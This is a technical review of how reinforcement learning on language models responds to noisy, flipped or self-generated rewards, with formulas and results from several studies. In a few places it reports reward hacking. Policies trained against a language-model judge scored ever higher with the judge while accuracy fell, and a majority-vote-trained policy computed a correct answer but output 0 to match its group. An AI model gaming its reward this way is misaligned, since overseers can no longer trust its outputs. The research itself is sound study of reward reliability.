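Let α and β again be the shares of correct and incorrect responses that an overseer accepts, and let C be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The average verdict on a response is then

β + J·C, where J = α − β.

The quantity J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a fully accurate answer key, 0 for one set by coin tosses and −1 for a fully reversed one.

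GRPO measures each reward against the mean of its group. If a share s of the group is correct, the group's mean verdict is β + J·s on average, and a response differs from it by

(β + J·C) − (β + J·s) = J·(C − s).

The constant β cancels, so an overseer's general leniency makes no difference here. The remaining term is J(C − s), where C − s is the difference under accurate verdicts.

In a group of eight responses, three of them correct, accurate verdicts put the correct responses 0.625 above the mean and the others 0.375 below it. An overseer that flips 40% of its verdicts at random has α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and J = 0.2. On average, its verdicts put the correct responses 0.125 above the mean and the others 0.075 below it, a fifth of the accurate figures. The verdicts on any one group may be badly wrong, but on average they still push training towards the correct responses.

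Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling by J is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random errors produce a mix of pass and fail verdicts even on problems the policy almost always fails, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks the advantages further. At a pass rate of 5%, flipping 40% of the verdicts in a large group would reduce the average push to about 9% of its strength without errors, rather than the 20% that J alone would give.

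Measured values of J are often well above 0.2. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model judging the same test rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated error rates for two reward models on GSM8K that imply J values of 0.46 and 0.59. However, real overseers' mistakes are rarely purely random, and J does not measure how systematic they are.

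### Slower, stalled and reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects a whole training run. In the simplest version of their theory, the policy gives either a correct or an incorrect response to a problem, and its pass rate p changes at the speed

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. Every term except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, the pass rate climbs towards 100%. If J is 0, it has no tendency to move either way, and if J is below 0, it falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, provided that J is positive.

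They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training on accurate verdicts. That estimate is optimistic for the last stage of training, because σ also matters. In their theory, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the overseer never rejects a correct response, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing the remaining errors to a hundredth would then require 100 times as many total training steps, instead of 10 times as many.

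A fuller version of the theory allows for several correct and several incorrect approaches to a problem. When J is positive, the correct approach that was most common at the start displaces the other correct ones. An overseer who judges only correctness therefore determines whether right answers beat wrong ones, but which correct approach remains depends on the base model's prior.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They trained it for 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight responses and no penalty for drift. They treated unit test results as the truth and flipped them at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

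| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every case. Accurate verdicts added 8.0 points and random ones added 0.6, so over 90% of the gain depended on the verdicts being correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the equivalent share was 26%, based on Shao and colleagues' scores.

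The policies trained by the two overseers with J = 0.3 performed differently, so J is not the only thing that matters. Rad and colleagues link the difference to the late-stage rates, but those rates imply a better result for the overseer that never rejects a correct program, and its policy did worse. The formula for the speed of learning explains the result better. At a pass rate of 12.8%, wrongly rejecting 70% of correct programs cuts the speed to about 52% of its clean value, while wrongly accepting 70% of incorrect programs cuts it to about 23%. False acceptances do more harm here because most of the policy's programs are wrong. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because it also gives about 52% for the overseer with J = 0.7, whose policy improved much more than either of these.

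The collapse at J = −0.1 is also larger than the theory predicts. The formula implies that the policy should at first decline at about 7% of the speed at which it learns from accurate verdicts, but it lost 12.6 points in the time that accurate verdicts added 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew longer as the policy got worse. The software gave zero reward to any response over the length limit, which would have added false rejections and lowered J further.

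The experiment also did not test whether noisy training eventually catches up. After two passes through the data, the policies trained on noisy verdicts were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. With a fixed budget or a penalty for drift, slower learning can lead to a lower final score. The theory treats clipping as negligible when updates are small, so it cannot explain the gains from coin-toss rewards that other researchers attribute to clipping.

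### Redundant labels

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the verdicts on a random 40% of questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on accurate verdicts. Training therefore produced most of the improvement even though the reversals had removed most of the information in the verdicts.

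If an overseer flips 40% of its verdicts independently and the pass rate is 50%, each verdict carries 1 − h(0.4), or about 0.03 bits about correctness instead of 1. The average push towards correct responses is a fifth as strong, but the random variation from one response to the next is about as large as before. Over n verdicts, the push adds up in proportion to n and the random variation in proportion to √n. Their ratio is therefore a fifth of what it would be with accurate verdicts, and restoring it takes 5², or 25, times as many verdicts. (Five times as many would restore the total push, but with more than twice the random variation.)

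Whether that matters depends on how many verdicts bear on what the policy has to learn. Suppose it has two habits. Working through a problem before answering gives the right answer 70% of the time, and answering at once gives it 30%. With accurate verdicts, about 24 on each habit are enough to separate their acceptance rates by three standard errors. With 40% of the verdicts flipped, the acceptance rates are 54% and 46%, and the same separation takes about 700 verdicts on each. Lv and colleagues' run supplied tens of thousands, which would have been more than enough to establish the better habit despite the noise, so cleaning the labels would have helped little.

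Random errors are less likely to average out when a lesson depends on only a few problems. If a particular theorem came up in ten training problems with four responses to each, 40 accurate verdicts might teach the policy which of two formulas to use, but 40 noisy ones probably would not. Random errors should therefore damage rare knowledge long before general habits, and a test that mostly measures general habits will show little harm.

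Two findings suggest that Lv and colleagues' policy learned something general. Performance levelled off within the first 150 steps, which covered at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 training problems. The policy therefore had little or no chance to retry a problem and get a corrected verdict, so the errors must have averaged out across problems. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Early in training, accuracy rose almost equally on problems with correct and incorrect labels, and accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind only later.

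The clearest evidence that the policy depended on the overseer's verdicts comes from Lv and colleagues' run with 50% of questions flipped, where J was 0 and training collapsed. If the policy had been ignoring the overseer, moving from 40% to 50% should have made little difference. The policy needed accurate verdicts to learn, though a small amount of accuracy was enough. Measuring what the overseer contributed requires a comparison with an overseer who knows nothing, because comparing 0% with 40% measures only the benefit of cleaner labels.

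Lv and colleagues' low starting score makes training look more tolerant of reward errors than it was. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 67.6% on MATH-500 without a chat template, so much of the rise from 5% probably came from learning to follow their prompt and format answers correctly. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced the gain by about a twentieth when measured from 5%, but by nearly half when measured from 67.6%, though the second comparison mixes results from different test set-ups. Both trained scores are also the highest reached during training, not the last.

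### Flipping whole questions

When Lv and colleagues flipped a question, they reversed the verdicts on all four of its responses. Flipping verdicts individually gives the same J, but the errors combine differently. Suppose a policy answers 12, 12, 15 and 9, and 12 is correct. An accurate overseer's verdicts are 1, 1, 0, 0. Flipping the question changes them to 0, 0, 1, 1. Flipping verdicts individually might produce 1, 0, 0, 1, which no longer separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

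Flipping all of a question's verdicts together therefore preserves more information for an ideal reader than flipping each one separately. At a pass rate of 50% and a flip probability of 40%, four verdicts carry about 3 bits about which responses are correct if they are flipped together, compared with 0.12 bits if they are flipped separately. The extra information separates the responses into two groups, one correct and one incorrect, but doesn't show which is which. Reinforcement learning cannot use this information directly, and it pushes the policy the wrong way on every flipped question.

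Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they considered flipping those for single responses too mild a test. They thought that rewarding only some of several correct responses makes rewards sparser and slows learning but has little effect on the final result. In later experiments on code, single flips did more harm.

The choice of algorithm may matter. Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second model's prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's mean. Suppose the policy fails a problem in all four attempts and the overseer flips the rewards for that problem, so that all four attempts earn a reward of 1. GRPO would make no update from this group. Under PPO, if the second model predicts an average reward of 0.3 on such problems, each wrong response earns 0.7 more than predicted, and the policy becomes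 more likely to repeat it. Failures with unflipped rewards cancel this effect on average, but only over many problems.

This could help explain why Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped. J was 0.4, twice its value in Qwen's successful run, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Llama also did much worse than Qwen even when the verdicts were accurate. A weaker model fails more problems outright and would receive more of these large, misleading pushes. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's limited reasoning ability and restrict their claim of robustness to models that reason well.

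Tolerance for reward errors was weaker on open-ended questions. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. Replacing the 75% model with the 85% one improved the policy's net win rate in head-to-head comparisons by only 4 percentage points, but the 65% model left the policy 25 points behind the best one. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, 65% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.3, which is higher than in the mathematics run that flipped 40% of questions. The weakest reward model also gave scores clustered near the middle of the range, so Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of wrong judgments from that of small differences between scores.

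### Rewarding phrases instead of answers

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B without checking its answers. They compiled 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that" and "first I need to", and gave each response 1/40 of a point for each phrase it used, minus a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the result with accurate grading, and then declined. The model kept revisiting its work until it reached the length limit, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

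They see this as direct evidence that reinforcement learning brings out abilities from pretraining and adds little new knowledge. But a reward can carry information about correctness even if the overseer never looks at the answer. For a graded reward like this one, the counterpart of J is the average reward of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. If correct responses contained 12 of the phrases on average and incorrect ones 8, the difference would be 0.1, and training would favour correct responses.

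Such a correlation is likely, at least at first. Lv and colleagues took the phrases from the outputs of a model they had trained on accurate verdicts, so the list reflects habits that this training had already reinforced, although they report that the phrases were also common in models trained on noisier verdicts. The later decline suggests that the correlation then weakened or reversed, as responses full of reasoning phrases ran out of space before giving an answer.

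Scoring the base model's responses for both phrases and correctness before training would show how informative the reward was at the start. A second run could reward 40 equally common phrases unrelated to reasoning. If that worked just as well, the case that the reward was uninformative would be much stronger. So far, the experiment shows that a policy can be trained for a while without checking answers if someone who knows what good reasoning looks like designs the reward.

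### Errors in groups and errors in single responses

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different patterns of error. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 responses to each problem and rewarding each response by the share of three unit tests it passed. In one version, the overseer reversed every result for the whole group of 16 responses with probability q. In another, it reversed all the results for individual responses, each with probability q. Both versions drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong label.

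Replacing each reward r in a whole group with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the accurate one. This factor equals J, and dividing by the standard deviation does not change it.

Single flips lack this property, and they do particular harm to groups whose responses all deserve the same reward. If all 16 responses pass every test, a whole-group flip gives them all a reward of 0, and the group still contributes nothing. With single flips at a rate of 10%, at least one correct response has an 81% chance of being marked wrong. If exactly one is, its advantage is −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each, though all 16 are equally good. These unwarranted advantages favour no particular response on average, but they add random variation, and they become more common as the policy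 improves and more groups are entirely correct.

The results fit this account. Qwen3 8B passed 48.7% of tests on 90 validation problems before training and reached a peak of 90.0% with accurate verdicts. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of single responses lowered the peak by 3.6 points, whereas flipping them on 30% of whole groups lowered it by only 2.1. J was 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the overseer with the higher J trained the worse policy. GLM4 9B, from another developer, also did worse with single flips than with whole-group flips at a rate of 10%. Most comparisons between error patterns rest on one or two runs each.

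Plesner and colleagues found only small losses from whole-group flips at moderate rates. Late in training, Qwen3 8B's average score was within one point of the accurate baseline at flip rates of 5% to 20%, though the 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. A single run on graduate-level science questions showed no loss at 30%. But the peak score was 8.3 points lower at 40% and 30.1 points lower at 50%.

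This is why their conclusion that an imperfect overseer can be good enough differs from the claim that random verdicts are nearly good enough. The table compares the gains from accurate, weakly informative and uninformative verdicts.

| Experiment | Accurate verdicts | Weakly informative verdicts | Verdicts with J = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, code | 8.0 | 1.8 to 3.2 (J = 0.3) | 0.6 |
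| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.0 | 67.2 (J = 0.2) | Training collapsed |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, code | 41.3 | 33.0 (J = 0.2) | 11.2 |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | – | 21.4 |

Uninformative verdicts produce most of the gain only in the last row. The 11.2 points in Plesner and colleagues' row probably overstate what uninformative verdicts can do, because their software deducted a quarter of a point from every response without a proper code block and never corrupted that penalty. The policy therefore received reliable feedback about format even at a flip rate of 50%.

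Plesner and colleagues' findings apply to errors that change each time a problem comes up. Wrong labels drawn from the model's own common mistakes stay wrong each time, so they do not average out. Zhu and Kang found that the damage grew with the share of such labels. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do not average out either. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language model as judge, the policy peaked early at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

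## How sensitivity to correct rewards grows with training length, difficulty and optimization pressure

Accurate verdicts accounted for about a quarter of the gain in Shao and colleagues' main experiment but over 90% in Rad and colleagues' experiment on code. Besides using different models, the experiments differed in the number of training steps, the difficulty of the problems and the settings of the training algorithm. These can all change how much correct rewards matter, so a low share describes the training regime rather than the model or the overseer.

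### Early gains need few correct answers

Early in training, a base model loses many points for reasons mostly unrelated to mathematical ability. It may fail to box its final answer, hit the length limit, or use a style of reasoning that works poorly for it. Many rewards discourage these faults, including some that grade most answers incorrectly. Once the faults are gone, the remaining errors are mostly mistakes in reasoning, and reducing them requires a reward that distinguishes right responses from wrong ones.

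Rahman and colleagues provide evidence for the first half of this account. They trained Qwen and Llama models with accurate rewards on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They considered a run saturated at the first step where its average training reward reached 99% of its eventual maximum. The table shows runs on eight problems and their gains, in percentage points, on one test from the same domain.

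| Domain and test | Model | Saturation step | Gain by then | Best further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Graphs, Quantum Lock | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
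| Graphs, Quantum Lock | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

Most of the improvement came before saturation, and it needed very few answers. When the eight-problem mathematics runs saturated, they led runs on 2,048 problems by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average across the mathematics tests. If the eight answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, the answer key would contain only about 80 bits. But learning can continue after saturation, as it did when Llama's score on Quantum Lock rose another 7.1 points after its training reward levelled off.

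In longer runs, policies trained on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels or Shao and colleagues' format reward fell further behind those trained on correct rewards as training continued. Policies trained on the random reward partly caught up, because that reward was slow to take effect. Sensitivity to correctness therefore does not grow steadily with training length under every corrupted reward. A comparison made too early can overstate the value of accurate rewards if the corrupted reward works slowly, and understate it if the corrupted reward works quickly and then stalls.

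### Wrong labels in three domains

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the answers to 0 to 90% of the training problems with wrong ones. For each chosen problem, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the label. Most runs used 2,048 problems and made 496 updates, so each problem came up about 15 times, always with the same label.

Most models scored about as well with up to 30% of labels wrong as they did with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama did worse on mathematics and science, and Qwen did worse on graph puzzles.

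This seems to contradict Zhu and Kang, who used similar labels and found a steady loss in performance with no safe threshold. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as robust. A model that still improves with 70% of its labels wrong may improve much less than it would with correct ones. Zhu and Kang's model also ended above its starting score on single attempts, even when every label was wrong.

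Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same at every level of corruption. It learned to match wrong labels about as easily as correct ones, whereas a model that relied on its own reasoning would have matched fewer wrong labels. Llama therefore matched its training labels most closely of the models, and it also generalized worst. Models that saturated quickly on clean labels also tended to tolerate wrong labels poorly, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorization.

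That pattern rests on seven combinations of model and domain that differ in several ways. The Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen models were base models. The graph experiments used larger models but fewer problems, at most 882 for Qwen and 256 for Llama. If those runs also made 496 updates, Qwen trained on each graph problem at least 36 times, which would make wrong labels easier to memorize regardless of what its pretraining covered.

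### Reasoning traces and continued pretraining

A natural guess is that models saturate quickly because they try too few approaches. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite when another language model compared the reasoning in different responses. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but in mathematics its working supported its correct answers much less often. (Two other models' ratings of this support agreed moderately to well with those of the main judge, with kappa values of 0.65 and 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

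To test whether training before reinforcement learning could change this, they continued pretraining the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned this model and the original on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either complete reasoning traces or only final solutions. They trained each of the four resulting models by reinforcement learning with eight problems, with majority-vote rewards, and with 70% of labels wrong.

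The model with both continued pretraining and reasoning traces did best in all three conditions: eight problems, majority votes and wrong labels. Reasoning traces alone brought modest gains with eight problems and with majority votes, but no meaningful gain with wrong labels. Continued pretraining followed by final solutions helped slightly with wrong labels and failed in the other two conditions. The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or declined in all three.

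This is good evidence that a model's preparation affects what it can learn from poor rewards, because all the models came from the same family. It is weaker evidence that supported reasoning is the cause, because the traces contained about a billion tokens and the final solutions about 270 million, and traces may also teach useful methods or longer working. The experiment also compares the preparations under weak rewards without measuring how much accurate rewards would add for each. A better-prepared model might learn more from wrong labels than a less-prepared one and still gain just as much from correcting them.

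### Self-generated rewards over a thousand steps

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used longer runs to compare five rewards that need no answer key and are based on either a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. In the majority-vote version, the overseer accepts whichever answer is most common among the policy's current responses. The accepted answers can therefore change with the policy, whereas Shao and colleagues fixed their majority answers before training.

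Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, majority-vote rewards matched or beat ground-truth rewards on three competition tests. Later, the policy's answers became more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct verdicts dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. In a separate run that combined the most stable settings, collapse came at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

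A wrong majority answer does less harm when the other wrong answers are scattered. Suppose three of 16 responses are right, five share one wrong answer, and the other eight are wrong in different ways. Majority voting wrongly accepts the five and wrongly rejects the three, but it correctly rejects the other eight, so half the rewards are correct. If training raises the common wrong answer to 14 responses, leaving one right answer and one other wrong answer, the majority label stays the same but only one reward in 16 is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

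He et al. analyse a version of this process and prove that if the most common answer never changes and every update strengthens it, the policy converges on giving that answer every time. Whether this helps depends on how often the model's most common answers are right.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. For only three problems did training change whether the model's most probable response was correct; otherwise it reinforced what the model already preferred. But when they trained it on six other problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Wrong rewards can therefore produce early gains, although both test problems had already proved easy to correct in the first experiment.

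Each reward failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a model assigns high probability to repeating text it has just written. Performance under majority voting declined more slowly, but it can also collapse. Rahman and colleagues show that a Qwen2.5-3B policy trained this way on science problems correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a physics problem. Every response in the group gave 0, so all of them earned the full reward.

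These runs show more clearly than any others that training on inaccurate rewards can match training on accurate ones early and then fall behind. This may not happen with every inaccurate reward, because here the errors grow with the policy's own mistakes. He and colleagues found that small datasets prevent collapse, so more training is not always harmful. An independent overseer with stable errors could avoid the feedback between reward errors and the policy's mistakes, though a longer run also gives a policy more time to find errors it can exploit.

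### Difficulty and familiarity

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined three surprising claims about reinforcement learning: that one training example can match a whole dataset, that rewards need not be very accurate, and that training only on failures can match standard methods. Many of these results appeared only when the base model already had a high pass@k on the task, meaning it usually found a right answer within several attempts. In harder settings, models learned little from these shortcuts, while standard reinforcement learning still worked.

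This is probably because a model with a high pass@k has more correct behaviour for sharpening to strengthen. When correct answers are uncommon, training needs rewards that identify them. The results on the 2025 AIME, where random rewards added little, fit this explanation, as does Rad and colleagues' code experiment, where the base model solved only 12.8% of problems.

But pass rates do not fully explain how well a model tolerates wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues filtered the training problems separately for each model and balanced difficulty as far as they could, yet Qwen still tolerated wrong labels better in mathematics than on graph puzzles. Familiarity from pretraining may matter beyond its effect on the pass rate, though the differences in model size and amount of data could also be responsible.

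Verdicts can also become less reliable on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based overseer without an answer key that rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. If a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 34% chance of containing at least one correct response. If the overseer rejects 49% of correct responses, the group has only a 19% chance of containing a correct response that it accepts. Training would therefore receive much less guidance on the problems where correct verdicts are most useful.

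The 49.0% comes from a fixed set of responses, not from reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a training experiment in which repairing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score by only 2.7 points, from 51.8% to 54.5%.

Greater difficulty does not always make inaccurate rewards worse. Majority-vote rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 in one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, although another study found that the majority answer was wrong on 73% of those questions. Hard questions can produce many different wrong answers, and a majority vote correctly rejects most of them. The advantage of accurate rewards must also shrink on the hardest questions, because if the policy never succeeds, even a perfect overseer has no correct answers to reward.

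### Learning rate and number of updates

Training length and difficulty affect what the policy still has to learn, while the algorithm's settings determine how much each reward changes the policy. The number of training steps is a poor measure of optimization pressure. Shao and colleagues made 2,400 updates in 300 steps because they updated the policy eight times per step, while Rahman and colleagues updated it once per step and made 496 updates in 496 steps.

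In Rad and colleagues' formula, the speed of learning depends on the learning rate multiplied by J. Doubling the learning rate can therefore make up for halving J on average. But it also doubles the random part of each update, so beyond some point a higher rate should make training on noisy verdicts unstable rather than faster.

There is little direct evidence. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain from random rewards. Their lower learning rate may be why, but they also cut responses short, which could explain the result too. A study by He and colleagues found that the batch size for each update and the number of responses per problem mattered considerably when training on self-generated rewards. Those settings affected how soon training collapsed, but the policy eventually got worse in nearly every case.

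### Large losses from random errors

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues) reports losses that vary far more than one would expect if random errors averaged out. The researchers flipped verdicts at random and trained five models with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent.

| Model and test | Accurate verdicts | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
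|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

Accuracy losses ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K at J = 0.1. Accuracy fell as errors increased for four of the five models, but Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7.

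These results reverse the usual ranking of model families. Llama was the most tolerant model on MATH, and the largest Qwen model was the least tolerant. The table has no scores from before training, though, so Llama-3.2-3B may have lost little because it had gained little from accurate verdicts. The errors also differ from Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout.

The study's proposed correction suggests that part of the loss came from the training settings. It subtracts the false acceptance rate from each reward and divides the result by J. GRPO compares rewards within a group, which cancels the subtraction, so in this version of the algorithm the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. At J = 0.3, this makes each advantage 3.3 times larger but adds no information about which verdicts were wrong.

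Even so, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 62.2% to 68.3% at J = 0.3, recovering half the loss. At J = 0.5 it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%, above the 65.7% it reached with accurate verdicts. The researchers suggest that the correction may act as regularization, which helps a model generalize. Alternatively, the original rewards may have been too weak relative to the penalty for moving away from the base model. In that case, the accurate run might also have benefited from larger advantages, and the losses in the table partly reflect a poor balance between reward and penalty.

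### The penalty for leaving the base model

*Noise-corrected GRPO* also proves that, with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it lasts. If the base model's pass rate is p₀, the final pass rate p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(J / (β√(F(1 − F)))),

where β is the strength of the penalty and F is the share of responses that the overseer accepts. The formula describes standard GRPO and assumes that each round of training fully balances reward against penalty, which real updates only approach.

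The theorem does not say that the loss is large. For a base pass rate of 20%, the formula gives these final pass rates:

| Penalty β | Accurate verdicts | 30% of verdicts flipped (J = 0.4) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 68% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 20% |

As the penalty weakens, the advantage of accurate verdicts over a coin toss keeps growing, but their advantage over verdicts with some random errors grows from 3 points to 32 and then almost disappears. A strong penalty prevents any reward from moving the policy far, while a weak one allows even a noisy overseer to move it nearly as far as an accurate one can, if training lasts long enough.

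Rahman and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001, and Shao and colleagues used none. If El Mansouri and colleagues' penalty was also weak, the theorem cannot explain losses of up to 30.7 points, and a limited number of updates is a more likely cause.

For self-generated rewards, a penalty can limit the damage as well as the benefit. Suppose that 40% of a policy's responses give the most common answer and the penalty's strength, β, is 1. If the penalty measures distance from the base model, a reward for agreement can raise that share to at most 64%. In their proof, He and colleagues instead measure distance from the previous round's policy. The limits for the next three rounds are then 83%, 93% and 97%, because the policy can move a little further each time. A penalty tied to the base model could in principle stop this, but at a strength of 0.001 the limit is practically 100%. In He and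 colleagues' experiments, tuning the penalty did not prevent collapse.

### Clipping and normalization

Clipping seems to reduce the damage from random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues trained their main models without it, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points. Clipping probably helps by stopping a few misleading verdicts from moving the policy too far in one round. Accurate verdicts were still needed, since the correction helped even with clipping on.

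Clipping cannot explain why Qwen tolerated wrong labels in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. With only one update per round, it never applied.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify errors. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) studied majority-vote rewards on test problems in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If eight of 64 responses share the most common answer, each gets an advantage of 2.65. If 56 share it, each gets only 0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces each accepted response seven times as strongly in the first case, when the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

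Removing this normalization raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024, a difference of about one and a half questions, and from 73.0% to 75.0% on a MATH test. Emphasizing rare acceptances is useful when the answer key is accurate, because they then mark rare successes. The best setting for a reliable overseer may therefore work poorly for an unreliable one.

### Variables that nobody has isolated

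The evidence is cleanest for training length, because researchers can compare checkpoints from the same run. But a later checkpoint has had both more updates and, usually, more training on each problem. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of problems with accurate rewards, but they did not vary how often each wrong label was repeated while holding everything else fixed.

The effect of difficulty is harder to separate from the effects of the model. Changing the task also changes how much similar material the model saw in pretraining, and choosing a stronger model changes far more than the pass rate. A better test would use one base model and one type of problem that a program can generate at many levels of difficulty, and train separately at each level on the same number of problems. Repeating the test after extra pretraining on similar problems would show how much familiarity matters.

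None of these studies varied the learning rate alone while comparing accurate with random rewards. He and colleagues varied the penalty and batch size, but they used self-generated rewards, so their results show when such rewards fail rather than how the advantage of accurate rewards changes. Clipping has been tested more directly, though some of those tests also changed the number of updates.

The runs, even Rad and colleagues' at 1,410 steps, are also too short to show whether the advantage of accurate rewards keeps growing over several thousand steps or levels off. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of one model on accurate, noisy and coin-toss rewards at several learning rates, and continue training them all well after the first one stops improving.

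## Capabilities the base model lacks

Most experiments so far trained models on problems they could already solve some of the time. Developers also want models to learn things they cannot yet do. How much an overseer can teach them in that case depends on how often the base model happens to get something right.

### Frequent, rare and absent abilities

If training samples a group of 16 responses to each problem, an ability counts as *frequent* when at least half of the groups contain a success, which requires a pass rate above about 4%. It counts as *rare* when successes occur but most groups contain none, and *absent* when the model never succeeds in any number of attempts a developer could afford.

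Whether a base model counts as lacking a capability depends on how many attempts the developer can sample, because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. If 1,024 attempts at a problem all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 0.3%. A capability with a pass rate of one in a million is absent for practical purposes, since only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

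The table shows how often a group of 16 responses is mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures. GRPO needs mixed groups to learn from accurate verdicts. The last column instead assumes an overseer that accepts 5% of incorrect responses and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups | Wrong answers accepted per right one, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 526 |
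| 0.001 | 1.6% | 53 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 15% | 0.0005 |

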